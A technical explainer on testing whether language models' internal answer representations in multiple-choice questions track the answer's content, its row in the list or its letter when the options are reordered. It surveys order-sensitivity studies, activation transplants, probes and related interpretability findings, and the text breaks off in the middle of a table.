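# Testing whether a language model's internal representation of an answer keeps its meaning when the answer options are reordered

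## Answer orderings, and what it means for a representation to survive them

A multiple-choice question gives a language model a list of possible answers, each with a label such as "A" or "B", and the model answers by printing one of the labels. The format takes little compute and a program can score it, so it has become a standard way to test what models know and, increasingly, what they prefer. It also adds a task, because the model has to choose an option and then print the label that option has in that particular prompt.

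Suppose researchers find a pattern of numbers inside a language model that appears whenever the model answers "green". The pattern may represent green, the first option on the list, or the letter A that the model is about to print. If green comes first and is labelled A in every prompt, no measurement on those prompts can distinguish these interpretations. Reordering and relabelling the options makes it possible to tell them apart, because green, the first position and the letter A no longer always occur together.

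The *content* of an answer option is the answer itself, such as "green". Its *symbol* is the letter, digit or word the model must print to pick it, and its *row* is its place in the displayed list. The *answer mapping* of a prompt assigns each content its symbol and row.

### How far order and labels move the answers

The distinction matters most where there is no right answer to check against. Claims about what a language model believes, values or prefers often rest on prompts that the model must answer with a letter. In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), the model reads two observations about the world and chooses which implied state it would prefer, replying only with "A" or "B". The models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) pick the funnier of two jokes, or the person to sacrifice in a moral dilemma. Each pair in that study appears in both orders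 equally often, under randomly drawn letters, which is the usual precaution. But a model that always takes the first option would still choose each item half the time, just as an indifferent model would. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), which tests models on forced choices between values, excludes DeepSeek from one comparison as "position-locked".

Researchers have known for some years that a model's answers shift with the order of the options. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved the correct answer of every question in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, to the same position. llama-30B scored 53.1% with the answers in their original positions, 68.2% with every correct answer under A, and 41.2% with every correct answer under D. They also tested whether the letter or the row was responsible. The share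 of right answers that gpt-3.5-turbo found varied across letters, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters, so that B could stand in any row, lowered this only to 5.1, while removing the letters lowered it to 1.0. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a standing preference for certain letters, which they call "token bias", is the main cause of this unevenness, and that the row has a smaller, irregular effect that depends on the model.

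In *Option Symbol Matters*, Yang, Jian and Li (2025) kept the options in the same order and changed only their symbols, from A–D to 1–4, i–iv or x1–x4. Accuracy changed by about 10 points on average. The worst case was Mistral-7B, which scored 80.4% with letters and 54.5% with roman numerals on a reading-comprehension test for middle-school pupils. LLaMA2-70B was much steadier, with a difference of little more than two points between its best and worst symbol sets on MMLU.

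Those are older models, but the effect persists in newer ones. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated each question's options through every starting position and measured the flip rate, which is the share of questions on which the model's choice of content changed between rotations.

| Model | Flip rate, MMLU | Flip rate, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.3% | 6.1% |
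| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.5% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.7% | 30.0% |

ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, is easier for all four models. A model can be about equally accurate wherever the right answer is placed and still change its answers when the options are reordered. When Hanna and Feng told Llama to reason before answering, the unevenness of its accuracy across answer positions on MMLU fell from 5.6 points to 0.8, but the share of questions on which it changed its answer stayed at 53%.

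Increasing model size only modestly reduces sensitivity to option order. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) tested models that pick from a given set of options, such as tools or actions on a web page. A model with 27 billion parameters lost only about 3 points less to reordering than one with 2.2 billion. Losses were small with 4 options, but many systems degraded sharply with 10. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), an audit of model verdicts, found mostly small order effects. The clear exception was gpt-5-mini, which favoured the last-listed option by 23.3 points when it answered yes or no, and the first-listed by 15.8 points when it restated its answer freely.

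Much of this unevenness may come from how close the options are in value. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports how often a model picks the same slot after the two options are swapped. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one option was plainly better. It happened 14% of the time when the options involved a trade-off and 42% of the time when they had equal utility. So position decides the answer most often in the cases that preference studies are designed to examine.

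A language model may have a stable view of the contents even if its answer changes when the options are reordered. Zheng and colleagues treat the probability of a letter as proportional to the model's prior for that letter times its "true belief" about the content beside it. Suppose the belief is 0.55 for green and 0.45 for red, and the prior is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. With green under A, green wins by 0.33 to 0.18. With red under A, red wins by 0.27 to 0.22, although the belief has not changed. But Zheng and colleagues assume that the belief stays the same under reordering, to make the calculation tractable. Perfectly stable behaviour would not establish this either, since a model could answer "green" under every ordering by working out afresh each time which row to pick and carrying forward only the row. Finding out whether the belief is stable requires examining the model's internal representations.

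### Reading and replacing internal states

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a running vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which researchers call the *residual stream*. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, write the update at position k and layer l as

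z(k, l) = z(k, l−1) + a(k, l) + m(k, l)

Here a is the output of the attention module, which can use the vectors at earlier positions, and m is the output of a small network that works on position k alone. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds to it. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final token and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get a score for every possible next token.

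A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read a property from these vectors. For example, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, take the vector r at the end of each option and fit weights w and a bias b so that σ(w·r + b), where σ is the logistic function, estimates the probability that the model will select that option. If a probe succeeds, the property is present in the vector. As Muratore and Mathis (2026) stress in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, this doesn't show that later layers use the property. Researchers have to intervene to find that out.

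The most important intervention here is the *transplant*. The model runs once on a *donor* prompt and once on a *recipient* prompt. At some layer and position, the experimenter replaces the recipient's vector with the donor's, lets the remaining layers compute as usual, and checks the model's output. *Test, then Route* (2026) transplants the last token's vector layer by layer to find which band of layers carries which piece of the computation. Transplants are also called activation patching or interchange interventions. Their advantage over adding noise or zeroing a vector is that the inserted value is one the model produces on some input, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues point out in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods.

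### What the state at the final token could encode

These experiments often use questions whose prompt contains the answer, such as "This object is green. What colour is this object?" Below is this question with its two options in both orders.

| | One ordering | The other ordering |
|---|---|---|
| First row | A. green | A. red |
| Second row | B. red | B. green |
| Correct output | A | B |

A competent model picks green in both cases. We can examine its residual stream at the final token, in the middle layers, shortly before it outputs the letter.

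The vector there could encode the content, green, in which case later layers would still have to match green to its letter in this prompt. It could instead encode the row, which is "first" in one ordering and "second" in the other. Such a code is a *pointer*, because it encodes the chosen option's position but not its content. The vector could also encode the symbol, A or B, and the remaining layers would then only need to pass the letter on.

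These two prompts separate content from row and symbol, but they don't separate row from symbol, because A labels the first row in both. Separating those two requires changing the letters as well, for example by starting the list with B or labelling the options X and Y.

The vector might also hold no choice at all, only the question's *request*, such as "find the colour of the object". Variengien and Winsor found states of this kind in tasks where a model retrieves a word from a text. They took the middle-layer vector from a prompt that asked for the city of a story and put it into a run on another story, about Bob in Paris. The model answered Paris. When they set up every run so that middle layers at the last token had access only to the request and late layers had to retrieve the answer, models kept more than 70% of their original probability for the right answer in 98 of 106 combinations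 of model and task.

A vector that carries the donor's request can be mistaken for one that carries the content of the chosen answer. Suppose the donor's question is "Which of these is a fruit?" and the recipient's is "Which of these is a tool?", both with the options "apple" and "hammer". If the transplant makes the recipient choose "apple", the vector may have carried the content, apple, or only the instruction to look for a fruit. Replacing "apple" with "pear" in the recipient's options would distinguish the two, because the instruction could still lead the recipient to choose "pear".

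### The condition, and how to score it

We can now state the claim that a representation keeps its meaning under reordering in a form that an experiment could refute. Let v be the content the model chose in the donor run, whether or not it was correct, and let π_D and π_R be the donor's and recipient's mappings from content to symbol. The experiment transplants the donor's state into the recipient.

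- If the state is a content code, the recipient prints π_R(v), the symbol that v carries in the recipient's own list.
- If it is a symbol code, the recipient prints π_D(v), the symbol that v carried in the donor's list.
- If it is a pointer, the recipient prints whatever symbol stands, in its own list, in the row where v stood in the donor's.

A representation is *mapping-invariant* if the content prediction holds for every content and every pair of mappings. The predictions all differ for the pair of mappings below.

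| Row | Donor | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A. green | C. red |
| 2 | B. red | A. blue |
| 3 | C. blue | B. green |

Let the donor run choose green. After the transplant, a recipient that prints B is *content-following*, one that prints A is *symbol-following*, and one that prints C is *row-following*. Had both prompts used the donor's list, every hypothesis would have predicted A, and a successful transplant would have been evidence for none of them in particular. Hence the need for a *cross-mapping transplant*, in which donor and recipient use different answer mappings. (Three options still leave a gap, because the recipient's own answer, the one it would give if the transplant did nothing, must coincide with one of the predictions. A fourth option closes it.)

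Muratore and Mathis give an example of the pointer case. The recipient's question is about the colour of coconuts. Its four options are labelled X, C, P and A, and the right one, brown, is second, so the model would normally answer C. The donor is a question with labels K, B, Q and D, and its right option is fourth. If the transplanted state holds the position, the recipient should now answer A, its fourth label. The donor's letter, D, is not among the recipient's labels.

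The same division applies when the intervention has no donor prompt. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies steering vectors, which are fixed vectors added to the residual stream to push a model's answers in some direction. Suppose a vector was built with "expected" under the letter C and is then added to a prompt where "expected" has the letter A. The vector should favour A if it affects content and C if it affects the symbol. Testing every pair of mappings is also feasible for a small number of options. Three options allow six letter assignments and six row orders, and the paper crosses these with three sets of symbols, which makes 108 conditions for each vector and test item.

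The usual score for such experiments is *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of transplants after which the model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicted. Each hypothesis has its own IIA, so the same batch of transplants has one for content, one for symbol and one for row. If the three predictions differ on every pair, these IIAs cannot add up to more than 100%. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues' benchmark scores the position of the answer and the answer token, but has no separate score for content.

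The score also depends on which pairs are tested. In that benchmark, the donor differs from the recipient in the position of the answer, in the letters, or in both. When only the letters differ, the answer is in the same row in both, so the pointer hypothesis predicts that the recipient's answer will not change, and a transplant with no effect counts as a success. This is very likely why Muratore and Mathis find that their control, a randomly chosen part of the vector, scores 33% for the pointer in every model they tried, which makes 33% the floor for the full set of pairs they used.

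### Same effect, same average

Much work on representations compares vectors directly, without transplanting them. For example, one could check whether the average activation for "green" is the same when green is labeled A as when it is labeled B. This geometric condition neither implies nor is implied by the functional condition above, which concerns what the rest of the model does with the state.

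Suppose the vector at some layer is the sum of c(v), which represents the content, and s, which represents its symbol. The average vector for green then changes whenever green's letter changes, so the geometric condition fails. The functional condition still holds if the later layers use only c(v). Now suppose the vector at this position contains c(v) but not s, and no later layer uses c(v). The geometric condition holds because the averages match exactly across orderings, but the functional condition fails because transplanting the vector has no effect.

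Both kinds of measurement fail to track function in some real cases. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026), GPT-2 Small's final-layer states for the same word in two contexts looked alike in activation space, yet swapping them carried the predictions of one context over to the other. Wong and colleagues projected the states at the option labels onto their main directions of variation and then shuffled the labels. The layout changed substantially for Qwen3-8B, while for Llama-3.2-3B it seemed to depend more on the order of the list. A changed layout shows that the labels affect these states, but not whether that effect influences the answer.

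The same caution applies to averaging over orders, a common step in geometric work. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) takes states at the answer letter in Qwen2.5-7B and averages the difference between the two options over both orders. In the simple sum above, this cancels the letter terms and leaves a direction for the content. This is a sensible way to get such a direction, but it is not evidence that the individual states survive reordering, because the letter terms would cancel even if they were ten times larger than the content terms and were the only part the model used.

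One must also say how much of the vector the claim is about. A residual vector carries many things at once, and a transplant of the whole vector moves the content, the pointer, the symbol and the request together. What the recipient then prints depends on which of them the later layers act on. A narrower transplant replaces only one component:

h′ = P·h_D + (I − P)·h_R

Here h_D and h_R are the donor's and the recipient's vectors, and P projects onto the chosen directions, so the rest of the recipient's vector is unchanged. A component may pass the test for content where the whole vector fails, because the whole vector also carries the donor's letter, which can determine the model's answer. Mueller and colleagues found that whole-vector transplants isolate a variable well in some layers but poorly on average, since the same vector holds both position and answer token. Muratore and Mathis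 reproduce figures for Gemma-2 2B on school science questions. The whole vector reached an IIA of 100% for the answer token at its best layer and 63% averaged over layers, compared with 74% and 43% for the position.

### Where in the model the condition can hold

No representation at the final position after the last layer can pass this test, because the printed token depends only on that vector. If the whole vector is copied from a donor run into a recipient run, the recipient must print the donor's letter, however its own options are ordered. This follows from the architecture and holds however well the model represents the options' contents, since it still has to print a letter. Late layers that follow the symbol are therefore no evidence against a content code in earlier layers.

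At the other end, the vector at the final position starts out as little more than the embedding of the prompt's last token. Donor and recipient normally end in the same token, say an opening bracket after "Answer:", so a transplant before the first layer leaves the output unchanged. If there is a content code at the final token, it must lie between these two ends, and the claim that a model has one is incomplete without a layer and a position. The range of layers may be narrow. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) reports that in Olmo 7B Instruct, on a colour question like the one above, last-token transplants before layer 24 did not change the predicted answer, and later layers seemed mainly to carry layer 24's contribution forward.

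The final token may also be the wrong place to look. Attention can fetch information from any earlier position, so the model could select an option while still reading the list and store the result at that point. Wong and colleagues used probes to read the winning option at the line break after the last option, well before the model reached the answer prompt. When they shuffled the letters but left the texts in place, the probe at the line break still tracked the winner's position but no longer tracked its letter. Since the texts had not moved, either a pointer or a content code could have produced this result.

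## How models turn a chosen option into a letter

A language model's internal state at each position can draw only on that position and earlier ones. In a list that begins "A. green", the model therefore builds its vectors at "A" without access to "green". A label's vector can encode the letter, its place in the list and the options before it, but not the option it introduces. The model can first combine the letter with the option's content at the option's words and the line break after them.

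This constrains how the model can get from a choice to a letter, because only attention moves information between positions. Each *attention head* in a layer computes a query vector q at the reading position, and a key k and a value v at each position it can read from. The larger the dot product q·k, the more of that position's value the head adds to the residual stream at the reading position. To copy the right letter from the list to the final token, a head needs a query at the final token that matches the key at the right label, and a query that encoded only "green" would not match that key.

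### Binding IDs and ordering IDs

However, a query and a label's key could both encode the same place in the list. The idea that models use places in this way comes from work on texts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", followed by a question about who loves pie. The pairings are new in each prompt, so the model must represent them in its activations rather than its weights. Feng and Steinhardt (2024), as summarised by Wong and colleagues, proposed that the model gives both members of a pair the same abstract tag, a *binding ID*, and later uses it to get from one to the other. Dai and colleagues (2024) then described an *ordering ID*, which encodes an item's position in the sequence. They found it in a small set of directions in the residual stream and showed that these directions influence which items the model pairs.

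An ordering ID keeps its meaning in another prompt, whereas a binding ID could be arbitrary and mean nothing there. If the final token holds the ordering ID for "second" and an experimenter moves it into a run with a different list, it should pick out whatever comes second in that list. In a multiple-choice question, the ordering ID is therefore a pointer to the option in that position.

### Does the model mark each option as right or wrong?

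Before a pointer can reach the final token, the model has to select an option. The simplest account is that it stores a score at the end of each option, higher for better answers, and later looks up the option with the highest score. Researchers call such a score a *correct-answer feature*. Wong and colleagues could tell whether an option was correct from the model's internal representation of the line break after it, as this account requires.

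But models can't answer every multiple-choice question this way, because a score at the end of an option can depend only on the text up to that point. Suppose the question is which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, and the first option is "rock". Rock is right if the second option is "scissors" and wrong if it is "paper", but the model has not read the second option when it scores the first. No fixed scores work for every pair, since rock would have to score above scissors, scissors above paper, and paper above rock. Fixed scores do work when the question is which number is largest, because the score can increase with the number, whatever the other options are. Scoring each option where it appears also fails when the question comes after the list, because the model has not yet read the question.

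Some Llama 3 models nevertheless answer question-last prompts almost as accurately as ordinary ones, at least on some tasks. The heads that contribute most directly to the printed letter are also nearly the same in both layouts. This is only weak evidence against correctness scores as the main mechanism in ordinary prompts, because those heads carry out the last step. A model could select the option in two different ways and still print the letter with the same heads.

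The argument from reading order rules out a finished score at the end of each option as a general mechanism. The model could still finish comparing the options after the last one, or use such scores only when the question comes first, as it does in nearly all the experiments here.

### From the chosen option to its label

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) traced the later steps in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Finding the letter turned out to be a separate skill from recognizing the right answer. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 32% on MMLU when it was scored by the probabilities it gave the answer texts, but 26%, about chance, when it had to give the letter. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 65% and 68% respectively.

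The final vector is the sum of what all the components add, so Lieberum and colleagues could calculate how much each one directly raised the score of the right letter. Just 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 of the small networks that work on one position at a time) supplied 80% of the positive contributions. When they replaced the outputs of all 45 with those from a prompt with a different right answer, the model mostly gave that prompt's letter.

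Among these components, the *correct-letter heads* attend from the final token to the label of the right option and copy its letter. Other heads in the group either attend to one fixed letter whatever the answer or spread their attention evenly over all four labels. None of the heads gets the letter from the words of the option, although the letter could have been available there.

To see what the correct-letter heads match on, Lieberum and colleagues split each query and each key into its average over many prompts and its deviation from that average:

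q·k = q_μ·k_μ + q_δ·k_μ + q_μ·k_δ + q_δ·k_δ

Only the last term, the product of the two deviations, carried significant information about which option was right. Compressing the deviations to three dimensions did not harm the heads' performance. In this space, the keys of the four labels formed four clusters, arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries pointed towards the cluster for the right answer's label.

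The clusters might stand for first, second, third and fourth, or for A, B, C and D. To find out which, Lieberum and colleagues changed the labels and transplanted the heads' attention, calculated in the three dimensions they had found with ordinary labels. With random capitals such as O, E, B and P, this recovered between a third and a half of the loss, which is based on the probability of the right letter. With digits, the correct-letter heads seemed to contribute nothing, though Chinchilla did badly on numbered lists. Changing the punctuation between options made little difference. The heads could not have relied mainly on a label's absolute position in the text, because donor and recipient prompts differed in length. The code therefore partly represents an option's place in the list and is partly specific to the letters A to D.

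The evidence on where the queries get their information is more preliminary. Three heads in layers 19 to 26, which Lieberum and colleagues call *content gatherers*, attend from the final token to the last words of the correct option. The strongest, in layer 24, had a small direct effect on the letters but a large total effect, because its output changed where the correct-letter heads attended.

The name describes where these heads attend, but not what information they retrieve. A head that attends to the end of "green" could retrieve the colour, the option's place in the list, or a signal that the option is correct. If it retrieves the colour, a later component has to convert the colour into a place or a letter before the correct-letter heads can use it. The layers in between could do this, since the correct-letter head with the largest direct effect is in layer 40.

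It is also unclear how the content gatherers find the right option. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that these heads use a compressed form of the question as their query, which matches the option most similar to it. Such a query would somewhat resemble the request states that Variengien and Winsor found in retrieval tasks. This mechanism would not need a correct-answer feature, and it could work whether the question came before or after the options.

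Lieberum and colleagues also describe how an attention head could find the answer from the labels alone. Label C comes after options A and B, so its vector can record whether either of them was right. The head could give no attention to labels that come after the right answer, and give each other label more attention the more wrong options come before it. If the third option is right, labels A, B and C have zero, one and two wrong options before them, and label D comes after the right answer, so the head attends most to C. The researchers think one head in layer 30 may do something like this.

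### When the vector begins to look like a letter

A pointer and a letter can have the same effect on the output but look quite different inside the model. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* compared two measurements in Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The first, *vocabulary projection*, multiplies a vector from a middle layer by the matrix that the model normally applies only after the last layer, to show which tokens the vector already favours. The second is a transplant at the last token between two prompts that ask the same question with the right answer in different rows.

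In Olmo, a single attention head was responsible for the change of answer at layer 24. In the projections, however, the largest increases for the right letter came at layers 26 and 29, so for a few layers the vector determined the answer without clearly resembling the letter. Attention also produced these later increases. Heads in layers 26, 27 and 29 widened the gap between the right letter and the others, while the small networks in those layers raised the scores of all four letters by about the same amount.

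When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, the projections of Olmo's vectors first favoured the unused letters A, B, C and D, then switched abruptly to the right label at layer 29. Qwen made the same switch at layer 23. Transplants in Olmo matched the projections, as a vector from a prompt with random letters transferred its letter only from layer 29 onward.

Layer 29 was also the key layer for transplants from lettered to numbered lists when the right answer stayed in the same row. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* suggests, as one possible explanation, that layer 24 encodes the answer's position and layer 29 encodes the symbol at that position. This fits the Chinchilla result. If a model's code for "second item" is partly a code for B, its vector will favour B even when the second label is Z.

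None of these transplants could have revealed a code for the answer's content. In the main experiment, both prompts said that corn is yellow and asked for its colour, so a vector that carried "yellow" would have left the recipient's answer unchanged, as would a vector that carried nothing relevant. Transplants before layer 24 did not change the answer, which is consistent with either possibility.

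### A causal model with two variables

Mueller and colleagues made the pointer idea into a hypothesis that could be scored. Their benchmark includes 260 questions about colours, each with four options, and a simple causal model of how a language model might answer them:

X = the row of the correct option

O = the symbol in row X

The causal model treats finding X as a lookup table from prompts to the numbers 1 to 4, without specifying how the language model does it. The hypothesis is about the next step, in which the language model uses X to retrieve the symbol.

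The two variables predict different answers when the donor differs from the recipient in both the row of the answer and the letters. Suppose the recipient's right answer is "D. brown", and the donor's list has the labels Q, Z, R and X with its right answer in the second row. If the transplanted state holds X, the recipient should print B, its own second label. If the state holds O, the recipient should print Z, even though its own list has no Z. These are the percentages of whole-vector transplants that gave the predicted answer:

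| Model | Row, best layer | Row, average over layers | Symbol, best layer | Symbol, average over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 77 | 44 | 100 | 61 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 68 | 46 | 100 | 77 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99 | 49 | 99 | 35 |

The near-perfect symbol scores mean little, because the last layer reaches them trivially, and the row averages are not far above the floor of about a third.

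In Qwen, the smallest of the three models, copying the whole vector at the best layer almost always makes the recipient print its own label for the donor's row, which is strong evidence for a pointer. In Gemma and Llama, no layer gave as clear a result, though the best row scores rose above 90% when Mueller and colleagues transplanted only a subspace fitted to the row. The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), from a competition that used the benchmark, reports substantial further improvements from non-linear methods.

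Mueller and colleagues also mapped where in Gemma the row could be isolated. It appeared in the middle layers, first at the label of the right option and then at the final token. A label precedes its option, so its vector can't normally encode that the option is the right one. The transplant at the label presumably moves the label's own place in the list, as an ordering ID would encode it. At the final token, the same kind of code can represent a choice.

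The benchmark only partly tests whether a representation keeps its meaning when the options are reordered. Its causal model has no variable for the content of the chosen option. If the donor and recipient prompts contain the same question about the same object, transferring a representation of that content should leave the recipient's answer unchanged. The benchmark counts this result as a failure for both variables whenever the row and the letters both differ. Mueller and colleagues also dropped every example that the model answered incorrectly, so their scores describe how models retrieve a letter when the answer is clear. These results may not carry over to the close choices in preference studies.

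### Pointers become unreliable in long lists

Much of the evidence for positional retrieval comes from very short lists, often with only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer ones, with donors and recipients built so that different mechanisms would give different answers. Here is a small example:

| | Recipient | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
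| Second pair | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third pair | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Normal answer | tea | pie |

The experimenters copy the last token's vector from the donor into the recipient. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms by what the vector encodes. If it encodes the second position in the list, the recipient outputs "jam" (the positional mechanism). If it encodes Ann, the person in the question, the recipient retrieves Ann's entry from its own list and outputs "ale" (the lexical mechanism). If it encodes a direct pointer to the word "pie", the recipient locates "pie" in its own list and outputs it (the reflexive mechanism).

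They found all three mechanisms. With twenty groups in the list, the positional mechanism controlled Gemma-2 2B's answer on its own only when the donor's place was near the beginning or end. In the middle, it accounted for about 20% of the model's behaviour. Many of the remaining answers there came from places near the right one, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A causal model that combined the three mechanisms predicted the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

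Most multiple-choice questions have four options or fewer, and positional retrieval should work well on lists of that length. A model that uses a pointer with four options may not use one with twenty. Blurred pointers might also be one reason reordering did much more damage with 10 options than with 4 in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, although that study did not examine the models' internal states.

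The three mechanisms have close counterparts in multiple choice if we treat each label and its option as a pair. The lexical mechanism would look up a label through its content, such as "green", and would make a transplant content-following. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that this mechanism can't work when the item to be retrieved comes before the item in the query. Given "Tim loves tea", a model can't use it to answer "Who loves tea?", because "tea" can't reach the earlier vector at "Tim". The standard layout "A. green" has the same order, with the letter before the content. We could test the effect of this order by putting the label after the content, as in "green (A)". The label's vector could then contain "green", and a content code at the final token could retrieve the letter directly. Content-following might become more common, or last into later layers.

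### Several codes in one forward pass

A model may use several of these mechanisms to produce a single letter. The final token could hold the request at first, then the content of the selected option, then its row, and finally its symbol. The line break after the last option could hold the row or the content while the final token still holds only the request. Transplants at two of these sites in the same model could therefore support different hypotheses, and both results could be correct.

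If an experiment changes only the labels, a pointer can therefore be mistaken for a content code. Suppose the donor's list is "A. green, B. red" and the donor run selects green. The recipient's list is "X. green, Y. red", and the answer to its own question is red. After the transplant, the recipient prints X. The donor's letter was A, so the vector did not simply carry the symbol, but a representation of green and a pointer to the first row both predict X. If the recipient's list were "X. red, Y. green", a content code would make it print Y, while a pointer would still make it print X.

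## Why a successful probe does not settle the question

A probe can also make a pointer look like a content code. This mistake is easier to miss than with a transplant because a probe gives a single accuracy figure, which can be close to perfect whichever code the model uses.

### When the mapping never changes

Suppose a researcher gives a model a thousand questions about coloured objects, always with the options "A. green" and "B. red" in that order. The researcher trains a probe on the final token's vector to read which colour the model chose, but could equally have trained it to read the letter or the row:

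| The model chooses | Content: green? | Symbol: A? | Row: first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | yes | yes | yes |
| red | no | no | no |

The three target columns are identical. Training uses only the vectors and the targets, so all three probes have the same weights and accuracy. Calling the result a "green probe" or an "A probe" is only a choice of name. Ten thousand more questions with this list would make the accuracy figure more precise, but the columns would still be identical.

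A version of this confound affects research on chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Researchers train probes to read the final answer from vectors partway through the reasoning, and often take success as a sign that the model has already decided. But just before a model writes its answer, the answer is also the next name it will write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, found places where the final answer and the next name differ. They gave models puzzles with several named candidates and kept the runs that ended in the right answer. From these runs they took the vector just before the reasoning first named a wrong candidate, provided it had not yet named the right one. They then fitted the same kind of probe separately to the final answer and to the next name. The table gives the accuracy for each, with an uninformed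 baseline's score in brackets.

| Model | Next name | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe for the final answer reached 85.7% accuracy one token before the model first wrote that answer in its conclusion. Sixteen tokens earlier, the probe was at chance, so much of its success probably came from the word that was about to appear.

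Han and colleagues found the reverse when they tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions. With a probe that used all the reasoning so far, the final answer was much easier to read than the next name. The model, task, positions and probe had all changed at once, so they could not tell which change was responsible. In multiple choice, the corresponding targets at the final token are the content of the chosen option and the letter the model is about to print. If each answer always has the same letter, no prompt separates the two.

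### When the mapping varies

One fix is to show the options in both orders equally often. A probe that reads only the letter then gets the colour right half the time, so a probe that scores 99% must be using more than the letter. But it may not be reading a representation of the colour that the model itself uses.

| Mapping | The model is about to print | Colour chosen |
|---|---|---|
| green is A | A | green |
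| green is A | B | red |
| green is B | A | red |
| green is B | B | green |

The colour is the *exclusive or* (XOR) of the letter and the mapping, so changing either one alone changes the colour, and changing both leaves it the same. No weighted sum of the two reproduces this pattern, so a linear rule that uses only these two can get at most three of the four cases right, or 75%. A linear probe can do better only if the vector has a direction that already combines them. It seems natural to assume that the model created this combination because it needed the colour.

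A linear probe can succeed on information that the model has no obvious use for. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an example in LLaMA-2-13B. The texts were statements such as "The city of Chicago is not in the United States", with "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front. Linear probes on the vector at the final full stop could tell almost perfectly whether a text had exactly one of two features, "Alice" at the start and "not" in the statement. When the experimenter shuffled the model's weights, the probe's accuracy was at most 75%, so its earlier success depended on something the model had learned and not only on the width of the vector.

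The effect doesn't appear everywhere. One commenter tried a similar test on another model and got above 90% accuracy for each feature separately but at most 75% for their XOR. Another reported that Pythia-70m, a very small model, exceeded 75% only in its last layer and at one point in training.

A likely explanation, which a third commenter proposed, is interference. The same attention heads may carry both features, so the model writes one feature slightly differently when the other is present. To apply this to multiple choice, let s be +1 if the model is about to print A and −1 if B, and let m be +1 if green has the letter A and −1 if red does. The model has chosen green exactly when s·m = +1. Suppose the vector is

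h = s·u + m·w + ε·s·m·x + noise

where u, w and x are perpendicular directions of length 1. The first two terms hold the letter and the mapping. The third is a small side effect of writing both into the same vector. A probe that reads along x recovers the colour, and it can do so even when ε is tiny, as long as the noise along x is smaller still. Nothing in this formula requires a later layer to read x.

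A toy network shows how such a direction can arise without any training for it. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a one-layer network whose outputs were the ANDs of pairs of on-off inputs (an AND is 1 only if both inputs are 1). Each neuron gave each input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, and output zero whenever its total was negative. For any two inputs, some neurons therefore have a positive weight on the first and a negative one on the second (P), some have the reverse (Q), and some have negative weights on both (R). If we ignore the other inputs and use a bias of 0.05, as Newgas does in the analysis, these neurons output the following:

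| Inputs | P | Q | R | (P + Q − 2R) / 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column, the XOR, is a weighted sum of neurons that the network developed for AND. Reading it out requires weights as large as 13.3, whereas reading out the first input alone requires none above 4 (if the readout also uses the neurons with two positive weights). A probe with a strong penalty on large weights will therefore tend to miss the XOR but still detect the simpler features. This is a reason to report probe accuracy under several penalties, though the network may still use a weak signal.

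With four options there are 24 ways to assign contents to letters, and the colour depends on the letter and the mapping in a more complicated way. An accidental combination of this kind is probably harder to read, so using more options should reduce the problem, but high accuracy alone still doesn't rule out such a combination.

### Control tasks

A probe can also learn the answer from details of its training data instead of reading it from the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this, using probes that read parts of speech from the language model ELMo. For the *control task*, Hewitt and Liang gave every word a random tag, so that "cat" might be number 37 wherever it occurred. Since the tags are random, a probe can only succeed by memorising which word has which tag. Their measure, *selectivity*, is accuracy on the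 real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
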